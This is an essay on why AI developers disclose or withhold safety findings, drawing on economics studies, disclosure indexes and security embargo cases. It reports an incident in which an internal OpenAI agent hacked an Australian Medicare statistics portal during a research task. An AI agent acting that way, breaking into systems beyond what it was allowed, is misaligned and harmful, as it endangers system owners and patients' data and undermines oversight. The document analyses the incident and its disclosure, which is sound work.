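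The fall in scores probably overstates the change in disclosure. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the index changed its criteria for the first time in 2025 and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The added companies cannot explain why Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, but the new criteria might explain part of it. Comparisons between companies in the same year are more reliable. According to Stanford University (2025), the best of the 13 companies scored around 75, a middle group around 35 and the lowest group around 15. Companies in the same industry face broadly similar competition, so a gap that wide suggests that managers have considerable choice about how much to disclose.

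The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded companies in July 2026. Its nine grades for information sharing ranged from B+ to D−, and six were D+ or lower. No company failed information sharing, although several failed other parts, such as risk assessment. Both indexes measure what companies disclose, so a low score does not show whether a company is hiding a commercial technique, an embarrassing failure or a real danger.

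### The Medicare portal

An AI agent built by OpenAI broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, and the government did not find out until September. The agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

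| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |

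For up to 54 days, OpenAI may not have known what its agent had done. It found the incident in a review of billions of past runs. Secrecy can explain only the 29 or more days between the record and the email, and OpenAI may have spent some of that time checking. The released messages do not establish OpenAI's motive. In the email, the company described the flaw, offered to brief the agency's security staff and said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

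Preventing misuse would have been a good reason to keep the flaw from the public until the agency had repaired it, but not to delay telling the agency, the only organisation that could repair it. During the delay, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

The government was slow too. OpenAI had written to an inbox meant for tips from the public, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials. Some government staff then worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to. Officials can have their own reasons to control when the public hears about a failure.

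Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "completely unacceptable", though he described its direct effects as minor. His government plans to penalise AI companies that fail to report such incidents quickly. Outsiders who test released models can also miss important risks. The agent in this case was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so tests of those models would not have covered it.

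### When distrust makes secrecy look responsible

A developer can also persuade itself that protecting its lead helps prevent misuse. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before resigning, describes how this might happen there. Anthropic justifies building powerful AI partly by saying that it does not trust others to lead. Zarkesh argues that this gives the company a reason to keep thinking badly of its competitors, because the more it trusts them, the harder it is to defend its own part in the race. Employees who would hate to find that their work had done harm face the same pressure.

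The letter is mainly about racing, but its reasoning also applies to secrecy. If a company believes that its rivals would use powerful AI badly, anything that helps them catch up will seem to contribute to misuse. The company then has two reasons to stay silent, keeping its advantage and preventing misuse, and people inside it may be unable to tell which one motivates them.

A company with an incentive to distrust its rivals may still be right to distrust them. Zarkesh's evidence is personal experience and several hundred conversations since leaving, which makes the bias believable but isn't enough to measure it. The letter also credits Anthropic with publishing valuable alignment research, giving outside evaluators access and delaying its next large training run. A company that cared only about its lead would be unlikely to do all three.

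Zarkesh gives perplexity as an example of what developers do guard. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Frontier laboratories treat their perplexity figures, and how fast they improve, as some of their most closely held information, because they show how far ahead a company is. The figures are also relevant to safety if developers want to agree on a pace for the whole industry, since each would need some way to check the others' progress.

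OpenAI recently published its figures, and Zarkesh calls this a true olive branch. The letter adds that OpenAI may also expect a perplexity-based limit to suit its competitive position, so disclosure can serve a company's interests just as secrecy can. Perplexity is only a rough guide to danger because it doesn't account for later training or safeguards. Whether it helps for rivals to know where they stand depends on the kind of race they are in.

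OpenAI had no assurance that its competitors would publish similar figures in return. When Joliot-Curie published in 1939, he revealed a fact about uranium that was the same in every laboratory, so other laboratories had no secret left to keep. OpenAI's figures describe only its own models, so its rivals can read them and still keep their own figures private.

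## How the gap could be measured

Companies rarely reveal what a secret earns them, so outsiders must infer whether a discovery was worth more to its holder than to society. They need to separate the benefit the discovery creates from the part its holder captures and from what the holder takes from others.

In the worked example with two developers, a researcher who saw only the discoverer's accounts would record a gain of 60 from the secret method and might not realise that its social value was only 40. A researcher who saw both firms' accounts would subtract the 45 transferred between them and record a gain of 15, but would miss the 25 that goes to the public.

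To measure the prize for being first, a researcher must know how both the winner and the loser fared. Firms and scientists rarely keep a public record of contests they lost, so the best estimates come from fields where such a record exists.

### The share that innovators keep

*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, a 2004 paper by the economist William Nordhaus, estimates how much of the benefit of new technology goes to the firms that introduce it. When a firm finds a cheaper way to produce something, the saving becomes either higher profit or lower prices. Nordhaus estimated the split from data on American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He put the innovators' initial share at around 7% and judged that competition then erodes it by about 20% a year. Over the life of an innovation, they keep about 2.2% of its value.

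The exclusivity period has a large effect on that figure. If a benefit lasts forever and we discount the future at 9% a year, innovators whose initial share of 7% shrinks by 20% a year keep 7% × 9/(9 + 20) = 2.2% of the total value. If their share shrank by only 5% a year, they would keep 4.5%.

Nordhaus's estimate covers business as a whole, so profit that one firm wins from another largely cancels out. A single innovator can therefore gain far more than 2.2% of its innovation's value, with much of the extra coming from competitors. His data also cover only what businesses produce and sell, so they would include very little of the benefit of a safety method that spares a passer-by an injury.

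### Spillovers and business stealing

In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) measured how close American firms were to one another in technology and, separately, in the products they sold. They used these measures to separate the benefits that firms give each other from the business they take from each other.

A maker of hospital scanners and a maker of airport scanners may use similar technology but have different customers. If one does more research, the other can learn from it without losing sales. If two firms instead sell similar products made with different technology, one can lose sales because of the other's research without learning from it. So if a firm becomes more productive when firms with similar technology do more research, that suggests a spillover. If its market value falls when firms with similar products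 do more research, that suggests business stealing.

Firms may also increase their research at the same time because they see the same opportunity, which would look like a spillover. To separate the two, Bloom and colleagues used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which made research cheaper for some firms than for others. They found that spillovers outweighed business stealing. An extra dollar of accumulated research spending returned about 55 cents a year to society and 21 cents to the firm.

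The same method applied to data up to 2015 gives a similar social return and a lower private one. We can split the result into its parts:

| Effect of an extra dollar of research capital | Cents a year | Part of the private return? | Part of the social return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's own extra output | 3.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Output taken from competitors | 10.1 | Yes | No |
| Extra output at firms with similar technology | 54.2 | No | Yes |

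The private return is 13.6 cents and the social return is 57.7 cents. About three quarters of the firm's gain is a transfer, as Hirshleifer would have expected. But spillovers are so large that society still gains about four times as much as the firm, which is the shortfall Arrow described. Both effects appear in the same data, and on average the shortfall is much larger.

The estimate of output taken from competitors assumes that when a competitor does more research and a firm's market value falls, half of the fall comes from lost output and half from lower prices. The private return would be about 24 cents if all of the fall came from lost output, and 3.5 cents if none of it did.

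Firms sometimes pay for what they learn from each other, which also makes the gap harder to measure. In *Measuring the Private and Social Returns to R&D*, Arqué-Castells and Spulber (2022) compiled technology deals between listed American firms, including licences, patent sales and joint ventures. The usual method treats all shared knowledge as free, so counting these payments narrows the gap between private and social returns. According to the University of Groningen's 2022 summary of the research, the gains from this trade explain about 10% of the firms' revenue.

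In preliminary figures from *Widgets and wodgets* (Arqué-Castells and Spulber, 2018), the correction raised the private return from 10% to 16% and the social return from 60% to 66% for the firms that supplied the most technology to others. The gap stayed at 50 percentage points, but the ratio of the social return to the private return fell from six to about four.

The correction would matter less for a safety method that a company gives away, since nobody pays for a licence. A more serious problem is that both versions measure output, so to apply either to safety knowledge, researchers would have to add the accidents that people outside the industry avoid.

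### A race to react first

High-speed share trading resembles Hirshleifer's corn forecast, because the winners profit from news that everyone is about to have anyway. Suppose the price of a contract linked to American shares jumps in Chicago. For an instant, prices of related shares elsewhere are out of date. Fast traders try to buy at the old prices while the sellers try to cancel their offers. Economists call this latency arbitrage.

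Ordinary market data show only completed trades and successful cancellations, so they leave out the losers of these races. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used all of the about 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange over 43 days in 2015, including the exchange's replies to traders who were too late. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to act on the same share, at the same price, at almost the same moment, and at least one succeeded and one failed. They valued winning by comparing the price in the race with the market price shortly afterwards.

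The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly later than the loser's but was processed first because of small random delays in the exchange's computers. The average race was worth only about £2, but the races made up about a fifth of trading in these shares. Six firms won 82% of them.

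Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the prizes come to about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion in share markets worldwide. The worldwide figure ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how a race is defined. It is extrapolated from one exchange and leaves out currencies, bonds and other assets that trade in similar ways.

The $5 billion measures the benefit taken from others. People who offer to trade lose money to the fastest firms, and they recover it by offering investors worse prices. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that eliminating the races would reduce this cost of trading by 17%.

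The figure does not measure the waste, which is mainly what firms spend to become faster, such as on microwave links and equipment next to exchanges. Models of patent races suggest that entry will push this spending towards the value of the prize, but if a few firms are hard to challenge, they may keep a good part of the prize as profit. The study also does not estimate the social benefit of correcting a price a few millionths of a second sooner, though that benefit seems unlikely to be large. Researchers studying a race for a safety method would have to estimate the social benefit of having the method sooner.

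### Scientists who finish second

Academic scientists compete mainly for credit. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured how much of that credit goes to whoever publishes first. They studied structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of molecules such as proteins. Journals require these researchers to deposit their results in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps the results hidden for two to six months, until publication.

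If two teams each deposit the same structure before the other's becomes public, they clearly made the discovery independently. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. They compared the team whose structure came out first with the team it scooped. The order of release was hard to predict from the teams' experience or reputation, though it was not perfectly random.

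Scooped papers received 21% fewer citations than the papers that beat them, so the loser still got 44% of the two papers' combined citations. The winner's advantage was therefore only about 12% of the total, compared with 100% in a winner-take-all race. Being scooped also reduced citations to the losing scientists' later work by 20%.

Reputation also affected the split. A well-known laboratory that scooped an obscure one received 65% of the citations, while an obscure laboratory that scooped a well-known one received only 46%.

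Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists what they would expect to happen to a paper they had just submitted.

| | Scientists' estimate | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 27% | 3% |
| Chance that a scooped project is still published | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost by a scooped paper | 59% | 21% |

Scientists expect to lose about 16% of their citations to rivals, but the actual loss is about 0.6%, so they overestimate the threat by a factor of about 25. This is a rough calculation that multiplies the chance of being scooped by the loss of citations. People decide how hard to race based on the prize they think is at stake, so measuring only actual payoffs could badly underestimate how strongly competition affects them. AI developers may also overestimate or underestimate the prize.

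In a companion paper, *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein examined how this competition affects research quality. They ranked projects by how many citations each was predicted to attract, using facts known before the project began. Projects near the top of the ranking were 60% more likely to be in a race than projects near the bottom. Scientists also finished them more than two months faster, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. The archive records technical measures of how precise each structure is and how well it fits the experimental data, so the comparison does not rely on anyone's opinion of the work.

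Important structures might simply be harder to solve. To check this, Hill and Stein studied government-funded groups whose job was to fill gaps in the archive and who cared less about publishing first. Quality fell less as importance rose in these groups, which suggests that competition explains part of the difference. In a separate survey experiment, researchers from several fields planned fewer quality checks when told that a project was very competitive.

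Later teams made up most of the lost quality, but they usually had to repeat the whole experiment to do it. Assuming a typical structure costs $120,000, Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, enough to repeat 19,000 to 55,000 experiments. Other assumptions about the price of an experiment widen the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

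When a safety method is flawed, the cost of repeating the work could be the smaller part of the loss. If a developer rushes out a flawed test and others rely on it for two years before somebody corrects it, the loss also includes any accidents that a sound test would have prevented. Researchers could make a similar comparison in AI by checking whether companies' safety results hold up less often than government institutes' results on similar questions, although the companies may be studying more difficult systems.

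### How long a discovery stays exclusive

If others will soon find the same thing, a secret is worth less to its holder, and everyone else loses less by not knowing it. Undisclosed software flaws and the archive of protein structures each provide a measure of how often this happens.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, analysed more than 200 flaws for which a private group had built working attacks between 2002 and 2016. The average flaw stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years. In a typical stock of such flaws, other people discovered and disclosed about 5.7% within a year. The two figures come from different calculations, so neither can be derived from the other.

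Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris found a higher rate the same year in *Taking Stock*. They counted duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, such as web browsers and the Android operating system, and estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws have a second discoverer within a year.

The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to keep a flaw secret. If the annual rate stays constant, the chance that somebody else finds the flaw within five years is 25% at a 5.7% rate and between 56% and 67% at the higher rates.

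Neither estimate is clearly better, because the samples differ. The flaws Ablon and Bogart studied came from specialists who wanted to find what others would miss. Herr and colleagues used flaws that people had reported for repair, which may be easier to find. Both studies miss anyone who found a flaw and said nothing, so the true rates are probably higher.

Both data sets were also collected before AI systems became good at finding flaws. If many people run similar AI systems on the same software, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and the exclusivity period will shrink. The older rates are therefore a doubtful guide to how long a flaw will stay secret now.

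OpenAI and Anthropic provided a case of near-simultaneous discovery in October 2026, when each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of short logical conditions can all be true together. It held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted it in work that The New York Times dates to 26 October in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input.

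Claude found the algorithm ten days before OpenAI released its result, so Claude cannot have learned it from that release. Stiglitz's measure values a discovery by how much sooner people get it. If either company had failed, the other could have supplied the answer within days or weeks, so by this measure each company's contribution was probably small compared with the importance of the result.

The ten days run from one company's discovery to the other's release, so they do not measure the exclusivity period. OpenAI's AI must have found its refutation before 26 October. In structural biology, the archive records when each team deposited its results. AI companies have no comparable record, and outsiders usually see only the release.

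This case also doesn't establish a general rate. People notice when two companies announce the same result, but they can't count discoveries that a company makes alone and keeps secret. The hypothesis was also a famous problem with a precise definition of success. A safety problem that few people work on, or that nobody has defined well, might go years without a second solver.

### What researchers could measure for AI safety

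No one has directly estimated the gap between the private and social value of AI safety knowledge. Gan's model comes closest to quantifying the prize for being first, but its figures are inferences from an assumed scenario. The race experiment offered its players only £2. Researchers could collect several kinds of evidence, each covering part of the gap.

The easiest measure is a count of the safety papers that each company publishes. Suppose one company publishes 40 of its 100 safety results and another publishes all 20 of its results. The count makes the first company look twice as open, even though it withholds 60 results and the second withholds none. The share of results published would be more informative, but only the companies know how many results they have.

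A count of papers also gives a minor improvement the same weight as a method that prevents serious accidents, and it depends on what the researcher chooses to call safety. Work that makes a chatbot obey its users would inflate the total if, as Nielsen argues, companies have ample commercial reasons to do it. Weighting papers by citations would help only a little, since Hill and Stein found that citations also reflect reputation and being first.

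Another possible measure is the delay between a discovery and its disclosure. An embargo policy, such as DeepMind's reported six months, sets a rule for some papers but doesn't show the actual delay. To measure that, researchers would need a reliable date for the discovery. A company could provide one without revealing its result by publishing a hash of a document that describes it. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and it would change if anyone altered the text. When the company later released the document, others could recompute the code and confirm that the document existed when the hash was published.

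Average delays can mislead because they leave out results that never appear. If a company publishes five results after six months and keeps another five secret forever, the average delay among its publications is six months. A register of hashes would at least show that five documents were still secret, provided the company registered everything. The length of a delay also doesn't show its cause. The company may have spent those months protecting its lead, checking the result or waiting for someone to fix a flaw.

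Researchers could then measure how long after a method's discovery competitors adopt it. The sooner they do, the smaller the prize for being first is likely to be. Measuring from publication instead would indicate how much benefit people lose even when nobody is keeping the method secret. The 2026 Singapore statement's finding about existing methods suggests that this loss may be large.

Adoption is hard to observe from outside. A competitor may use a published method without saying so, or use a weak version and advertise it as the full method. It may also have found the method independently, in which case the first company's secrecy did not hold the competitor back. Slow adoption could mean that the method is expensive, that it works only on the first company's systems, or that it mainly protects people who are not customers.

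The closest measure of private value is the smallest payment a company would accept to publish what it knows. A company asked directly would have a reason to exaggerate, but economists have a way to discourage this. The company states its lowest acceptable price, and a funder then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the stated price, the company must publish and receives the offer. Otherwise it receives nothing and can keep the knowledge secret.

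In the worked example, the discoverer loses 45 by publishing. If it states a price of 70 and the offer is 60, it misses a profit of 15. If it states 30 and the offer is 35, it must publish at a loss of 10. Its best choice is to state 45, whatever range the offers come from. For a method that would attract no customers, the honest price could be zero or less, and a company that still refused to publish it would probably have some other motive, such as avoiding blame.

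Even if the discoverer stated its price honestly, much of the gap would remain unmeasured. The 45 excludes what the discoverer would have lost if its rival had found the method instead, which is part of the gain from being first. It also excludes the benefit to others, so a company might ask for the same 45 to publish a method that helped nobody else.

The funder also needs some way to judge the method before promising to pay, which brings back Arrow's problem of selling information. A company that expects several offers may split one result into many, or withhold results in the hope of selling them when it would otherwise have published them. Companies with the most valuable secrets may refuse to take part, so the prices researchers observe would probably be too low.

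None of these measures shows how many customers a company takes from its rivals. Services that sell access to several companies' models could supply some evidence, because their records show when customers switch. Researchers could look for switching after one company introduces a safety feature that others lack. But companies often introduce such features together with more powerful models, and customers may switch for the extra power. A feature added to an existing model would give a cleaner test.

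Researchers could estimate the benefit to bystanders by comparing how incident rates change at companies that adopt a method with how they change at companies that have not yet adopted it. This might work for common harms, such as fraud or leaks of private data, if companies report them consistently. But a company that improves its monitoring when it adopts the method may appear to become more dangerous, because it detects incidents it used to miss.

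The value of preventing rare catastrophes is much harder to measure. Suppose a method halves a company's annual chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%. Across ten companies with independent risks, the chance of no disaster in ten years would be about 37% without the method and 61% with it. A decade without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that the method worked, even though preventing one disaster might be worth more than all the method's other benefits combined.

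## What to publish, to whom and when

A developer has to decide what to publish long before anyone can measure the value of its findings. In 2016, when the leading AI companies still published much of their research, Bostrom concluded that whether this openness was good for the world depends on the kind of information.

| Kind of information | Bostrom's view of openness | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
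| Safety methods and known risks | Good, if it gives away little else | Outsiders can use the methods and help to improve them |
| Goals and governance | Generally good | Rivals who trust each other have less reason to cut corners |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed | Society can prepare, but close rivals may race harder |
| Source code and science | Good early on, risky near the end of a race | More competitors can catch up with the leader |

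The danger in the last row is that the leader loses the option of slowing down. Suppose a control mechanism takes six months to build and test once the rest of an AI system works. A developer with a year's lead can spend those six months and still finish first, but one with a two-month lead can't. In a close race, developers are also at a disadvantage if they use a safety method that makes their system slower.

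Openness also lets small teams compete. In a simple model of Bostrom's, building an AI takes several key ideas. If each researcher has a 10% chance of finding a given idea within some period, a group of ten has a 65% chance. When the AI needs three ideas and nobody publishes, the group is about 276 times as likely as a lone researcher to find all three. If two of the ideas are already public, the group is only 6.5 times as likely to find the third. Having more teams in contention makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

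Early openness may be fairly harmless, because old findings will have spread anyway by the time the race is close. Developers could therefore publish now and stop later, and many have since become more secretive. But if a developer can stop publishing at any time, its openness won't convince rivals that it will share the benefits of advanced AI.

Bostrom also suggests why outside help might improve safety more than performance. Developers get more frequent and objective feedback about what their systems can do than about whether they are safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. An unusually careful developer might still prefer to keep less careful outsiders away. But most developers probably think they are unusually careful, so this is a weak reason for secrecy.

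### Findings that serve both ends

The table implies a simple rule of sharing safety findings and keeping capability findings private. The post *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* urges governments to adopt this rule, arguing that alignment methods don't help anyone train bigger models, so a country that publishes them makes its adversaries safer and gives up nothing.

The main difficulty is that many findings advance both safety and capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made chatbots less offensive and also much easier to sell. The post places findings on a spectrum. Tools for inspecting a model's internals, safety tests and monitoring systems are mostly about safety. For mixed findings, the post suggests leaving out details that would make a system more powerful, even if others then cannot fully reproduce the work. Where that is impossible, it favors publishing anyway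 and accepting a small gain in capability.

That concession weakens the claim that publishing does no harm. A finding can also strengthen a rival even if it contains no capability research. In the restraint game, the safer method only prevents accidents, but it makes racing worthwhile for a state that would otherwise have held back.

Someone also has to decide which findings count as safety research. A developer that decides for itself has an incentive to classify anything commercially useful as capability research. The post proposes that an independent public authority with technical expertise decide instead.

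Guest and colleagues suggest considering whether to share some dual-use findings only with groups working to reduce risks from AI. They think national AI safety institutes might be well placed to distribute this information.

Suppose publishing a finding would prevent harm worth 100 but cause harm worth 80 by speeding up a race, a net benefit of 20. If the developer instead tells only twenty groups, each with a 2% chance of leaking the finding, there is a 33% chance that it gets out, so the expected harm is about 27. Restricted sharing is then worth 33 if the groups can deliver 60% of the safety benefit, which is better than publishing, but only 3 if they can deliver 30%.

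Restricted sharing suits tests and warnings better than methods. A safety institute can use a new test on every developer's models without explaining how the test works. But a training method prevents accidents only if the developers themselves use it, and they are the competitors from whom the finder wanted to keep it. Sharing only with groups working to reduce risk may not exclude them, because each could fairly describe its own safety team as such a group.

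### Why scientists share

Scientists compete too, yet when Louis and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 geneticists, 91% agreed that researchers should share all their relevant data. The philosophers Michael Strevens and Remco Heesen have each tried to explain this support for sharing with a model in which scientists care only about getting credit.

Strevens models teams that are trying to make the same discovery, where the first to succeed gets all the credit. Exchanging information makes each team more likely to succeed eventually, but a team worries that it will reduce its chance of finishing first when both would have succeeded. Strevens shows that several kinds of exchange leave this chance unchanged, for example when sharing lets both teams finish the same number of months earlier.

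Suppose the leading team has a 60% chance of eventually succeeding and its rival has a 40% chance, and the leader would come first in 80% of the cases where both would succeed. Sharing raises their chances of success to 75% and 60%.

| | Leader gets the credit | Rival gets the credit | Nobody succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | 55.2% | 20.8% | 24% |
| Both share, leader still usually first | 66% | 24% | 10% |
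| Both share and become equally fast | 52.5% | 37.5% | 10% |

In the second row, both teams gain from sharing. But each would gain more by taking the other's information and giving none back, which would raise the leader's chance to 69% or the rival's to 31.2%. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the teams need an agreement to share. Strevens argues that they would choose to share everything, because an agreement to share only certain things would be too hard to run.

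The third row probably describes AI developers better. A laggard learns more from the leader's capability findings than the leader learns from the laggard's, so sharing narrows the gap, which hurts the leader. A developer might sign an agreement if it didn't know whether it was ahead, but people who run AI companies tend to believe they will win.

A finding that only prevents accidents should not change which developer wins. If developers care at all about accidents, Strevens's reasoning suggests that all of them would gain from an agreement to share only safety findings. They would be most tempted to break it by withholding safety findings that also improve performance.

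In Heesen's model, scientists can have reason to share their results even without an agreement to do so. A project has several stages, and a scientist who completes one can publish it for credit or keep it secret to get a head start on the next. Publishing is the better choice for the scientist as long as the early stages earn at least as much credit, relative to their difficulty, as the later ones.

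Suppose two equally fast scientists are competing on a project with two equally hard stages. One has just finished the first stage, and her rival will publish it if he finishes it too. If she publishes, she gets the credit for that stage and has an even chance of winning the second. If she keeps quiet, she has an even chance of finishing the second stage before he finishes the first, in which case she gets all the credit. Otherwise, he gets the credit for the first stage and they compete evenly for the second.

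| Share of credit for each stage | Expected credit if she publishes | Expected credit if she waits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 10% and 90% | 55% | 72.5% |

In this example, waiting is the better choice once the second stage is worth more than twice the first. An AI company earns most of its money in the last stages, when it has a system to sell, so under Heesen's model it has little reason to publish along the way. A university researcher who makes the same discovery gets credit for each paper, and so has a strong reason to publish it.

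### Publishing every capability finding

Strevens's and Heesen's models both suggest that companies will keep their capability findings private, and under the rule about safety findings, they should. But Gan argues that a race would be safer if every laboratory published all its capability findings immediately, because they would all slow to the pace they would choose under a common rule.

In this version of the model, the laboratories advance together from the same published findings. Their speed depends on *z*, the average share of computing power that they spend on capability research. They all finish on the same date, *T*(*z*), and face the same cumulative hazard, *H*(*z*). Each laboratory's payoff is

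*U* = e^(−*H*(*z*)) × e^(−*rT*(*z*)) × (*Π*/*N* + *B*).

In the first step of the proof, when one laboratory does more research, every laboratory finishes sooner by the same amount. Each therefore has a 1/*N* chance of winning the prize *Π*, however much research it does.

The second step removes the hazard externality. Each laboratory supplies 1/*N* of the average, so its extra research has 1/*N* of the effect on the finishing date and 1/*N* of the effect on the hazard. The effect of its own research share on the logarithm of its payoff is therefore

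(1/*N*) × (*r* × months saved − hazard added),

where both terms in the second bracket are for a small rise in *z*. The factor 1/*N* makes the whole effect smaller but cannot change its sign. Each laboratory prefers to slow down exactly when slowing down would benefit the group.

With Gan's baseline numbers, the average share of computing power used for capability research therefore falls from 50% to 0.06%, as it would under a common rule.

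This can be reconciled with Bostrom's warning that openness makes a race closer and more dangerous. Bostrom considers developers who share their algorithms but still differ in computing power, or who could win by adding one last private idea. Openness then lets more of them catch up without removing the prize for being first. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams with nearly equal capabilities give up almost all their caution. If both arguments are right, partial openness could be worse than secrecy.

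Gan names three ways in which real releases fall short of the ideal:

- A laboratory that publishes after a delay keeps a head start for that long. In Gan's formula for the contest, a one-month lead over two level rivals raises the chance of winning from 33% to 35%, and a six-month lead raises it to 44%.
- Laboratories may keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again.
- Foreign rivals can read the findings too, and the model leaves them out.

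The model also assumes that the prize survives publication and that only the original laboratories can win it. If anyone could use the findings to build a competing system, the prize might be worth little. Arrow would then expect companies to invest too little in research. That would also slow development, but companies with so little to gain might oppose the policy or move elsewhere.

The proposition applies only to capability findings, so it gives no reason to withhold safety methods. Gan notes that publishing safety methods has different effects from publishing capability findings.

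### Telling the maker first

Software security has a routine for findings that help both attackers and defenders. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately. The maker prepares a fix, and both parties announce the flaw and the fix on an agreed date. Distributors sometimes get the fix early so that their users can install it as soon as the flaw is public.

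The silence before an announcement, which security researchers call an embargo, gets harder to keep the longer it lasts and the more people know. Suppose ten organisations know about a flaw, and each has a 0.2% chance of leaking it on any day. The chance of a leak is then 24% within two weeks and 75% within ten weeks.

In October 2026 an embargo on two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, broke down. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) reconstructs what happened.

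| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | The security firm Calif discovers the problem while working in an OpenAI programme |
| Following weeks | OpenAI and another security firm, Wiz, each find it independently |
| 20 October | Identification numbers for the flaws begin to circulate on online forums |
| 21 October, 07:41 UTC | The distributor Chainguard releases software containing the fix, more than six hours early |
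| 21 October, later | PHP's maintainers release the fix to everyone |
| 22 October | The date on which they had planned to release it |

Calif also posted a video demonstration by mistake, and copies spread after the firm deleted it. The British government took more than 30 services offline while staff installed the fix.

The embargo still mostly served its purpose, because the maintainers had a fix ready when the news leaked and only had to release it a day early. If Calif had told the public in August, attackers could have started work before anyone could install a fix.

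However, the secret may have been less safe than it seemed. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, three days before the leak. A few maintainers had known of the bug for two years, according to *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026). Three teams then found it within weeks of each other, so an attacker might well have found it too. When rediscovery is that quick, a long embargo protects people less, and the maker has more reason to release a fix quickly.

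Chainguard's early release protected its own customers a few hours before everyone else but put other users at greater risk. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language, complained that attackers could study the fix while everyone else was waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive did not dispute the timing but disagreed with the criticism. Maintainers could avoid the problem by giving distributors less notice, though more users would then have to wait for the fix after the announcement.

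Reports of the damage vary. Arghire describes mass activity soon after the fix came out, whereas SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports few signs of widespread success. Both could be right if most attempts failed. Corvin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers took over 24 firewalls and reached a network linked to the American government.

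Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. We can't tell from the modest damage, because the shutdowns and hurried repairs may have limited it.

Coordinated disclosure would be harder to arrange for AI models. A way around one model's safeguards may also work on other companies' models, so the finder might have to tell several competitors at once. Each might need to retrain its model, and the quickest company could safely announce the problem long before the slowest could.

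### When no single maker can supply a fix

RSA is widely used to encrypt data and sign documents, and longer keys make it more secure. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that AI agents working with cryptographers found two weaknesses in the use of short, old-fashioned keys. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

DeepMind could not have handled this as Calif handled PHP. No single company maintains RSA, and nobody has a list of everyone who still uses short keys, so only a public warning could reach them all. The warning did little harm, because anyone who heard it could switch to longer keys, which were already available.

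A practical attack on 2048-bit keys would be much harder to announce, because so many organisations depend on them. In Tangermann (2026), *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, the cryptographer Yu Yu advises a company that found one to tell the world that the attack exists, withhold the details, and give people time to move to safer systems.

How well this works depends on how soon others find the same thing. If they have a 20% chance of finding it each year and the move takes three years, there is a 49% chance that someone finds it before the move is complete. The announcement could raise that chance. An OpenAI researcher quoted by TechTarget said that people everywhere began looking for the flaw as soon as the rumour about PHP spread.

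Vague news can also frighten people with little cause. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, advises on how to disclose a break in an encryption method. In late November 2026, an Anthropic engineer shared a link to a statement the panel had not yet published, which fed rumours that an AI company had broken 2048-bit RSA. Germany's cybersecurity agency began reviewing the claim. Otto (2026) noted in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that no public evidence confirmed a practical break.

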